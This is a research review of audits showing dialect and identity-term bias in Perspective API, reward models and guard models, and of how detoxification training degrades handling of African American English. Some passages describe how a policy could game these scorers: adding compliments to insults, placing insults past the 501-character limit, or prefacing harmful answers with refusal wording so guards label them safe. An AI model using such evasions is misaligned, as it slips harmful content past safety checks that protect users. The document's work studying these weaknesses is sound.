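Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.95, although speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the second sentence as harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) use this pair to illustrate the problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Most of the paper concerns large sets of tweets, because one chosen pair can't show how common such errors are.

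Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a word-based model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. They then trained classifiers on two popular research datasets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and compared false positives by dialect.

| Training data | Wrong label | Harmless AAE tweets that received it | Harmless white-aligned tweets that received it |
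|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"Harmless" here means only that human annotators had not given the tweet that label. On white-aligned English, the classifiers made the opposite error and missed harmful tweets. The one trained on the larger dataset assigned no problem label to 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% for AAE. Overall accuracy would have hidden the bias in the smaller dataset, where the classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Most tweets in that dataset were offensive, so a classifier that labelled nearly every AAE tweet offensive could still score well.

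The evidence about Perspective is more mixed. Its toxicity score correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the smaller dataset and 0.45 in the larger one. But the correlation was only 0.056 in 100,000 random tweets, and in a sample of tweets by users who had reported their race, the score's correlation with being African American was 0.042. The creators of the smaller dataset had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech lexicon, so it contains far more disputed vocabulary than ordinary conversation does. Perspective could still make huge errors on particular phrases despite a weak average correlation, since many tweets probably contain none of those phrases. These correlations also can't separate bias from real differences in toxicity. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

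Their explanation is annotation bias, which comes from how tweets are labelled rather than how they are sampled. Annotators see a tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Many do not speak AAE, and they read a friendly "ass" or a reclaimed slur as an insult. The majority judgment becomes the label, and the classifier learns to associate those words with offence. If the same kind of annotators also label the test set, the classifier's mistakes count as correct answers. Collecting more tweets does not help, because the new labels would contain the same misreadings.

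Sap and colleagues tested this explanation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgments of each under three conditions. A control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third group saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The results for AAE tweets were as follows:

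| Information shown | Could offend someone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The percentages count "yes" answers and exclude "maybe". Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. When annotators judged whether a tweet offended them personally, only information about race made a statistically significant difference.

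The experiment supports annotation bias, but Sap and colleagues named the dialect and also told annotators that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", count as harmless in AAE. For some tweets, this nearly told annotators the intended answer. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and the researchers acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the results. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment shows that labels change with context but does not measure how much a classifier would improve.

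### Reclaimed words and replies to hate

Tone causes similar errors within a single dialect. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, scored tweets by drag queens with Perspective and found that it rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. They attribute this partly to mock impoliteness, the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. The result reflects both Perspective's mistakes and its focus on rudeness, since a white nationalist can argue for segregation politely.

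Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite that shows which kinds of sentence classifiers get wrong. They interviewed 21 staff members of 16 organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Many harmless cases differ from a hateful one by only a few words. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended label. In December 2020 they tested Perspective's "identity attack" score on the suite, counting scores of 0.5 or more as hateful.

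| Kind of case | Example | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | A swearword aimed at a group | 100% |
| Harmless profanity | A swearword about a bad day | 98.0% |
| Neutral statement about a group | "I live with two [group members]" | 84.1% |
| Positive statement about a group | "I love [group]" | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | A speaker's cheerful use of a slur | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | A sentence calling a quoted insult hurtful | 15.6% |
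| Negated hate | "No [group member] deserves to die" | 3.8% |

Overall, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless cases to be difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often Perspective misjudges ordinary text. The results do show that it flagged hateful phrases even when the rest of the sentence reversed their meaning. If the general toxicity score has the same weakness, a policy that quotes an insult to condemn it would receive a lower reward than one that changes the subject.

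Perspective's accuracy on this test's template cases was similar, between 79.6% and 80.8%, for all seven target groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. But groups with equal accuracy at a cut-off can still receive different scores, and a reward also depends on differences below the cut-off. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

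### Harm that classifiers miss

Audits also count the harmful texts that a classifier misses. Training a model with the classifier as a reward can make such texts more common. In a separate experiment, *Lost in Moderation* compared the services' outputs with human labels on four datasets, each balanced between hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones, and Perspective's results varied widely.

| Dataset | Kind of text | False positives | False negatives | AUC |
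|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long, explicit comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 97.2% |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit posts | 42.3% | 20.6% | 70.2% |
| SBIC | Real posts with stereotypes and implicit hate | 21.8% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| ToxiGen | Largely machine-written implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

Implicit hate belittles a group without slurs or threats, often through stereotypes, irony or coded language. Perspective missed three-quarters of the implicit hate in ToxiGen. This is worrying for training because a language model wrote most of ToxiGen's sentences, and a policy's outputs also come from a language model. However, ToxiGen's creators included adversarial examples, and Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with its labels more often than with HateXplain's.

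For a reward without a cut-off, the AUC column matters more than the error rates. On ToxiGen, an AUC of 82.9% means a harmless text outscored a hateful one in about one pair in six. That is much better than the 75.4% miss rate suggests, because many hateful texts scored below the cut-off but still above the harmless ones. On HateXplain, the ranking was wrong in about three pairs in ten, even though that dataset contains explicit hate. On Civil Comments, it was wrong in only one pair in thirty-five. Jigsaw published Civil Comments and reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data, so Perspective's high accuracy may apply mainly to comments like those it was trained on.

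To find out why the services failed, the researchers used SHAP, which masks words and measures the effect, to estimate how much each word had contributed to a score. Two of them read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. They attributed about a quarter of Perspective's misses to implicit hate and 8% to positive words that had lowered the score. Words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" contributed most to its misses on ToxiGen. A policy could in principle exploit this by adding compliments to an insult. The two researchers also thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful and 11% of its supposed misses were not, so the published error rates are somewhat uncertain.

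Over-reliance on identity terms helps to explain both false positives and false negatives. A classifier that raises the score for the word "gay" can flag a harmless autobiography and miss an attack that never names its target. Hartmann and colleagues found that, across the five services, neutral LGBTQIA+ content was flagged too often and implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people was detected too rarely.

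Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation did not mention this limit, according to a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings that Hartmann and colleagues cite in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. If so, an insult after the 501st character would not affect a reward calculated in one call.

Balanced test sets also make any classifier look more useful than it would be on real traffic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier makes errors at the rates Perspective had on Civil Comments. It would flag 79 hateful posts and 327 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be mistaken. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that Tonneau and colleagues (2025) found Perspective very poor at detecting hate speech in real-world settings, but better than the academic models they tested. A team that replaced Perspective with an academic classifier could therefore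 get a worse reward.

### Languages

A multilingual classifier can score the same statement differently in two languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective gave German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. On average, a moderator relying on the scores would have acted against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translations of the same tweets. The researchers found the effect across various translations, topics and data sources, though translations that soften insults might account for part of such a gap.

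Perspective can also err in the opposite direction, by scoring abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2021 comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, report that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With the reward 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y), the insult would earn 0.90 in Hindi and 0.03 in English. This example covers only one word, and the comparison predates the paper in which Lees and colleagues described Perspective's multilingual model, so it does not show how Perspective generally scores Hindi today.

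Test suites make broader comparisons possible, but some problems do not carry over between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts Röttger and colleagues' tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. An auditor who used only the shared tests would therefore miss reclaimed slurs, one of Perspective's weakest areas in English.

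### What Jigsaw did about the bias

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the identity-term problem as well as measure it. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles as harmless examples of the affected terms, using enough for each term to bring its share of toxic examples down to the dataset's average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. By the frequencies they report, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 passages. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless instead of paying annotators to label every passage, and in a check of 1,000 examples, 99.5% were harmless.

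The researchers measured the disparity by adding up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. Rebalancing reduced this total by 29%, which left most of the disparity in place. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised the total by 5%, so the benefit came from the choice of passages. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Rebalancing depends on someone listing the right terms. The test set included "blind" and "deaf" but had no term for mental illness, which received the highest score in the later disability examples.

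Jigsaw then released data that let outsiders look for bias in real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes nearly two million labelled comments, including 450,000 annotated for the identities they mention. Jigsaw used this dataset for a public competition to build toxicity classifiers with less identity bias. Jigsaw's *Research* page also lists a dataset of veiled toxicity, a study showing that raters' own identities affect how they label identity-related comments, and a paper on the limits of a bias metric that Dixon and colleagues had introduced. Lees and colleagues' multilingual model, which Jigsaw put into the live service, came with further techniques for reducing bias.

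Later audits suggest that this work helped with the problem it targeted. In HateCheck, Perspective correctly classified 84.1% of neutral statements about groups, compared with 20.6% and 58.7% for two classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained on the same Twitter datasets Sap's team had used. In *Lost in Moderation*, neutral sentences containing an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. "Gay" was still among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives on HateXplain. Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech also remained difficult for Perspective, probably because judging them requires context. Jigsaw had studied the role of context too, and found that seeing the previous comment changed some human judgments of toxicity but did not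 improve its classifiers.

Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw with being unusually open for a commercial provider. They caution that the amount of criticism reflects how much Jigsaw disclosed and does not show that Perspective was worse than services nobody could inspect.

### Causes that outsiders cannot trace

Jigsaw did not publish enough information for outsiders to explain the disparities they measured. Perspective might overrate the toxicity of African American English because few annotators spoke it, because the instructions led annotators to treat profanity as toxic, or because the training comments contained few friendly uses of the dialect. Any of these would produce the same high scores. Sap and colleagues' experiment supports the first explanation for two Twitter datasets, but testing it for Perspective would require records of who labelled which comments.

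The annotation instructions are a plausible cause because they were broader than Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but annotators could apply the label if either condition held. A rude joke between friends could count as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Hiring AAE speakers as annotators would help with misreadings of the dialect, but would do less to fix instructions that treated any rudeness as toxic.

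Audits also go out of date, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Audit results do not automatically carry over to reward models trained on human preferences, which need their own dialect tests. Even for Perspective, Sap and colleagues' results do not show how it would score a model's own sentences in African American English, because the tweets they tested were written by people.

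## Audits of newer reward models and guard models

The main downloadable replacements for Perspective are reward models and guard models. Developers usually build both from large language models, so the models can take in more context than an older toxicity classifier. Recent audits suggest that they repeat some of the older classifiers' errors, although the evidence on dialect is mixed. Like the audits of Perspective, these audits tested only the scorers, without using them for filtering, steering or policy training.

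### Dialect in the response

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on matched texts in AAE and mainstream American English. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items. They converted these to AAE with ten rules for grammar, such as dropping "is", and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They counted a reward model as correct on an item if it scored the better response higher.

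All 17 models were less accurate in AAE than in mainstream English. Average accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78% to about 74%. The largest drop was 7 points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, one of the models correctly scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN, but in AAE it reversed the ranking.

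In this test, the prompt and both responses were in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty for AAE would have cancelled out and cannot explain the lower accuracy. A policy trained on AAE conversations would more often receive the higher reward for the worse answer.

Mire and colleagues directly compared the scores of matched texts to test whether the models also penalise the dialect itself. The result depended on who had written the AAE.

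| Source of the AAE texts | Models scoring mainstream English higher | Models scoring AAE higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based conversion of RewardBench | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| People, mostly on Twitter | 6 | 9 | 2 |

On the converted texts, the average gap ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English. On the human-written texts, it ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

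Neither dataset settles the question. The conversion rules preserve meaning well, but AAE-speaking linguistics students rated texts with the pronunciation spellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. One converted response contains "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would give such a text a lower score even if it was not biased against AAE. The human-written texts are more natural, but they are mostly tweets, and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. Reward models are built to score answers to questions, so their scores for stand-alone tweets may mean little.

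Mire and colleagues also tested whether the rewards would steer a conversation in AAE towards mainstream English. For each AAE prompt, they compared an AAE response with its mainstream equivalent, and all 17 models scored the mainstream responses higher on average. The gap averaged about 0.57 standard deviations across the models, compared with about 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English. Matching the prompt's dialect therefore had little effect on a response's score.

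This test used only the converted texts. If these gaps also hold for natural AAE, they would affect training directly, because the policy's alternative responses to one prompt would receive different rewards. It is unclear how often AAE speakers want a chatbot to answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English.

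Finished chat models show a similar preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured mainstream continuations even after text in AAE. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the preference most strongly. This fits the idea that reward models push policies towards mainstream English, but it doesn't show that they caused the preference, which the models could have learned from pretraining text.

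### Dialect in the prompt

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a much less consistent pattern in ten reward models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Elle used reasoning problems with parallel versions in AAE and mainstream English. Each model scored the same correct answer once after each version, so any difference in score came from the problem's dialect.

Eight of the ten models showed a significant average difference, but its direction depended on the task. The figures below are mainstream scores minus AAE scores, averaged over the models.

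| Task | Score difference | Version with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Mainstream English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAE |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAE |

All of these effects were small, at no more than 0.25 standard deviations. Training could also reverse which problems a model favoured. One reward model from the research institute AI2, built on the base version of Llama 8B, favoured mainstream problems by 0.41, while another, built on the instruction-tuned version, favoured AAE problems by 0.19.

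These differences are weak evidence about whether a policy would stop writing AAE, because the dialect is in the problem and the policy writes only the response. If the dialect changed the score of every response equally, the change would cancel when responses to the same problem were compared, like any error that depends only on the prompt. The dialect would matter if it changed which response scored highest, but Elle could not measure that because it scored only one answer per problem. It would also matter in filtering, since a developer who kept only the conversations above a fixed score would discard more algorithm problems in AAE than in mainstream English, and perhaps fewer planning problems.

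Elle also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". The pooled gap was 0.55 points, and the dialect words still scored higher after Elle adjusted for the models' different scales. So the reward models do not simply penalise a list of AAE words. But the two lists differ in more than dialect. "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English, and informal words may sound warmer. Models that score an isolated word highly also might not do the same for a whole response in AAE.

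The two audits therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the response, which is what a policy controls, and found large gaps on converted chat data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle varied the dialect of the problem and found small gaps in both directions. The audits also used different reward models and kinds of text. *Rejected Dialects* is better evidence about what a policy would gain by avoiding AAE, but its strongest results depend on artificial sentences. *The Dialect Tax* is better evidence that a result from one task or model version may not carry over to another. A more decisive audit would have AAE speakers write natural responses to ordinary chatbot prompts, then compare those with mainstream English responses of equal quality.

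### Identity terms

Some reward models also give very low scores to the names of social groups. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten downloadable reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "homosexuals" scored near the very bottom, among fragments of computer code. In another, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens, along with slurs and words for violent crimes.

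Almost any group name is an odd answer to that question, so the researchers compared the models' scores with human choices from a website where 12,515 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts 1.8 million times. "Black people" ranked around 200th of more than 7,000 items in the human choices, but around 6,600th on average in the reward models' scores. The site's users were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the models also ranked "human sexual activity" thousands of places lower than people did. A search for the short answers that one of the models scored lowest turned up "Jews" as an answer for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. This suggests that the word itself lowers the score, whatever the answer would imply about the group.

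Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. That would be the same sampling bias that led Jigsaw's early classifier to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity. They could not confirm this because developers publish too little about their preference data.

Such a penalty is hard to compare between reward models because each has its own scale. In this audit, the scores' standard deviation ranged from about 3.5 in one model to around 0.03 or less in another. A penalty of 0.1 would be negligible in the first model but about three standard deviations or more in the second. A developer who swaps reward models but keeps the same β could therefore change the strength of training by a factor of a hundred.

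Identity statements can also raise a reward. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models on open preference data, including answers from a legal advice forum. They put different short statements in front of identical answers and compared the rewards. With a reward model based on Llama 2 7B, an answer beginning "I am a woman" beat the same answer beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" beat "I am white" about 79% of the time. An answer with any of these statements usually beat the same answer without one.

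The effect was strong enough to change which answer the model scored higher. When the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points from its usual 79%. A policy trained with such a reward could score higher by stating an identity in its answers, whereas a classifier that penalises "I am a deaf person" would teach it to avoid such statements. Kumar and colleagues point out that people do not normally write this way, so the test shows that the model is sensitive to these statements but not how often that would matter. The preference data came from particular forums and annotators, and a reward model trained on other data might favour other groups.

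### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A developer who downloads a reward model inherits choices made by at least two other teams. One team trained a general language model on a huge amount of text. Another turned it into a reward model using a comparatively tiny amount of preference data, so the reward model may keep some of the original model's leanings.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing ever. When the question was positive, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the question was negative. The differences were moderate,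 at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in their word probabilities before any reward training.

Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained pairs of their own, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences, and a Llama and Gemma pair from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000. That team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved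 its leanings.

The controlled runs are strong evidence that the base model matters, because nothing else differed within each pair, but they cover only one-word answers to unusual questions. It is unclear whether reward models inherit dialect preferences from their base models in the same way. One reason to expect this is that Elle found that nine base models all had a higher loss on AAE than on matched mainstream text. But the AI2 models whose dialect gap changed direction after instruction tuning suggest that later training can override the base model's influence.

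### Identity and language errors in guard models

Guard models still seem to have several of the older classifiers' weaknesses. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three guard models in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. They measured how often each model flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate and how often it missed implicit hate.

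| Guard model | Harmless English cases flagged | Implicit hate missed: English | Implicit hate missed: Arabic | Implicit hate missed: Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the counter-speech and 52% of the reclaimed slurs. These rates are lower than Perspective's in 2020, but rewarding a policy for avoiding the "unsafe" label would still discourage such sentences.

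The larger Qwen3Guard was better in English but missed more implicit hate in Arabic and Hindi. Its AUC was 0.84 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, where its ranking was close to random. Moving the cut-off between safe and unsafe can't fix that, and neither can using the guard's probability as the reward instead of its label.

Sabadin and colleagues gave the guards each sentence as if it were a user's request to a chatbot. The guards are meant to judge such requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech, so some of the errors may come from testing them on a task they weren't designed for. The guards could also score responses from a model being trained differently from these sentences. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety-detection systems, though they did not test its products.

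Guards raise fewer false alarms on a broader mix of content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards on six English datasets, each with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

A policy trained against ShieldGemma would seldom lose reward for harmless text, but it would also have lost none for half of the harmful items in this test. ShieldGemma's content policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. One of the datasets contains harmless statements about minority groups, but Hu doesn't report errors by group or dialect. Neither guard audit compares matched texts in AAE and mainstream English, so they don't show whether guards penalise the dialect as some older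 classifiers did.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models can also mistake the wording of a refusal for safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced this to training data, because developers often collect safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful responses from models that comply. In one widely used dataset, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had a "harmful" label. A guard trained on this data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when the response also contains harmful content.

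The researchers tested nine guards from six families. They added a short refusal to otherwise unchanged harmful responses and counted how often the verdict switched from harmful to safe. For the most affected guard, WildGuard, at least one of three refusal wordings switched the verdict on more than a third of the harmful responses in one test set and more than half in another. Adding unrelated sentences had almost no effect on WildGuard's verdicts. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe responses were much less affected, which supports the training-data explanation, although these guards also differed from the rest in other ways.

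A policy rewarded by a vulnerable guard could earn a "safe" label by combining a refusal with the harmful answer it appears to refuse. Many chat models already produce refusals, so a policy would easily find the wording during training, though the combination may be rarer. The same weakness can affect evaluation. WildGuard supplied the safety scores for the Qwen3-4B training run, in which almost all answers became refusals. Most were probably genuine, but WildGuard's verdicts alone could not reliably distinguish them from harmful answers that contained a refusal.

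## Training experiments: what models lose when a toxicity classifier guides them

To find out whether a language model picks up a classifier's errors, researchers have to guide the model with the classifier and then test it. Two papers did this in 2021, and both found that detoxification hurt performance more on African American English (AAE) and text about minority groups than on other text. Both used filtering and steering, not reinforcement learning. Studies that used Perspective as a reward have measured how much less toxic the model became, but apparently never whether it got worse at a dialect.

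### Detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways. DAPT, a form of filtering, trains the model further on harmless comments only. The other three methods steer the model as it generates text. PPLM is the gradient-based method that Gehman and colleagues had also tested. GeDi adjusts the probability of each token using a second, smaller language model trained on harmless text. The simplest method generates ten continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

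The researchers trained their own classifiers on Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset. GPT-2 could therefore inherit biases in Jigsaw's labels, but not errors specific to Perspective. The study used Perspective only to sort the test tweets into toxic and harmless ones.

The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 on some text is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. The model only reads text in this test, so a rise in perplexity means it has become worse at predicting that kind of language.

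With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless mainstream tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets containing identity terms. It also rose disproportionately on African American English (AAE) equivalents of the mainstream tweets. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the mainstream ones. At the strongest GeDi setting Xu and colleagues plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

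GeDi can push the probability of some tokens almost to zero, and a few such tokens are enough to give a tweet an enormous perplexity. The last figure above therefore doesn't mean that the model's own writing became hundreds of times worse, and the trend is more informative than the size of the ratio. At GeDi's default strength, perplexities were nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

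A mismatch between training and test texts could also explain the results. The detoxification methods used news-site comments as training data, but the test texts were tweets. If AAE tweets differ more from such comments than mainstream tweets do, perplexity on AAE could rise faster even with unbiased labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch accounts for part of the general loss of quality. They don't report a control model fine-tuned on a random sample of comments, including toxic ones, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

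The bias was probably larger than it looked, because the test included only harmless AAE tweets that Perspective had given low toxicity scores. It left out the harmless tweets that Perspective scores too high, which a biased detoxifier would be most likely to suppress.

Perplexity cannot measure the effect of picking the best of ten continuations, because that method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The researchers used crowdworkers to evaluate this and the other methods. They prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream tweets, and each model wrote 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2.

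All four methods produced less toxic text than ordinary GPT-2, but the text was usually of lower quality. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic, and every method except DAPT produced less fluent text. Quality was even lower on every measure after AAE prompts, and relevance fell the most. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often after AAE prompts as after mainstream ones. GeDi continued one AAE prompt, about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". With only 50 prompts per dialect, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the methods did worse on AAE in both the human judgments and the perplexity results.

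Xu and colleagues conclude that AAE speakers might have to switch to mainstream English to get good answers. They also worry about models that avoid whole subjects, citing Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Filtering the training data with Perspective

Welbl and colleagues applied Perspective itself before training. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, removed those above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

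These thresholds are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to cautious filtering, but it may be a better guide to reinforcement learning, because the reward 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y) also varies with small differences between low scores.

The strictest filter lowered the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17. It also made the model worse at predicting text in general, and much worse at predicting text with high toxicity scores.

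| Model | Loss on C4 text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on C4 text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no Perspective filter | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, no Perspective filter | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The small model in the last row is weaker than the large unfiltered model by about the same amount on both kinds of text (0.25 and 0.29), whereas the filtered model's loss rose by 0.17 on one and 0.90 on the other. General weakness therefore can't explain the uneven damage, and the filter is the likely cause.

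Welbl and colleagues then measured how much filtering raised the loss on text about different groups and in different dialects. They compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same documents, so that they would not attribute a group's high loss to filtering when its text was already hard to predict.

- For Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412). After filtering, the loss was higher for women.
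- For sentences about American ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering then raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans, according to a chart that Welbl and colleagues published with the paper.
- For tweets, the unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on mainstream English. Filtering raised the loss more on AAE at every threshold.

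The result for Hispanic Americans suggests that a classifier can introduce a new bias as well as magnify an old one, because the unfiltered model had no such weakness. The dialect result looks more like magnification, since only about 0.07% of C4 documents are in AAE. C4's creators had also removed pages containing blocklisted words, so even the "unfiltered" model had learned from filtered text.

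These loss gaps are fairly strong evidence that filtering did harm, because both sets of training documents came from the same source. They don't show how the models' writing changed. The researchers prove that a model can have a small gap for some group and still be strongly biased in what it writes.

### What human raters found

The most heavily detoxified model combined the strictest data filter with PPLM and a filter on finished outputs. It was almost perfect by Perspective's measure, with a 0.01 probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts. To check whether such improvements were real, Welbl and colleagues had a pool of 49 annotators rate 300 continuations per model, with at least three ratings per continuation.

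The annotators confirmed that detoxification worked, since models with lower Perspective scores generally also had lower human toxicity ratings. But after strong detoxification, they judged far fewer of the continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be toxic, and most of those high scores were false positives.

This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose Perspective flags 1,000 of a model's outputs, of which 900 are toxic and 100 are false positives. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic outputs but only half of the false positives, 45 toxic outputs and 50 false positives remain. False positives now make up 53% of flagged outputs, up from 10%. A developer who keeps training to remove the remaining flagged outputs will then suppress more harmless text than toxic text.

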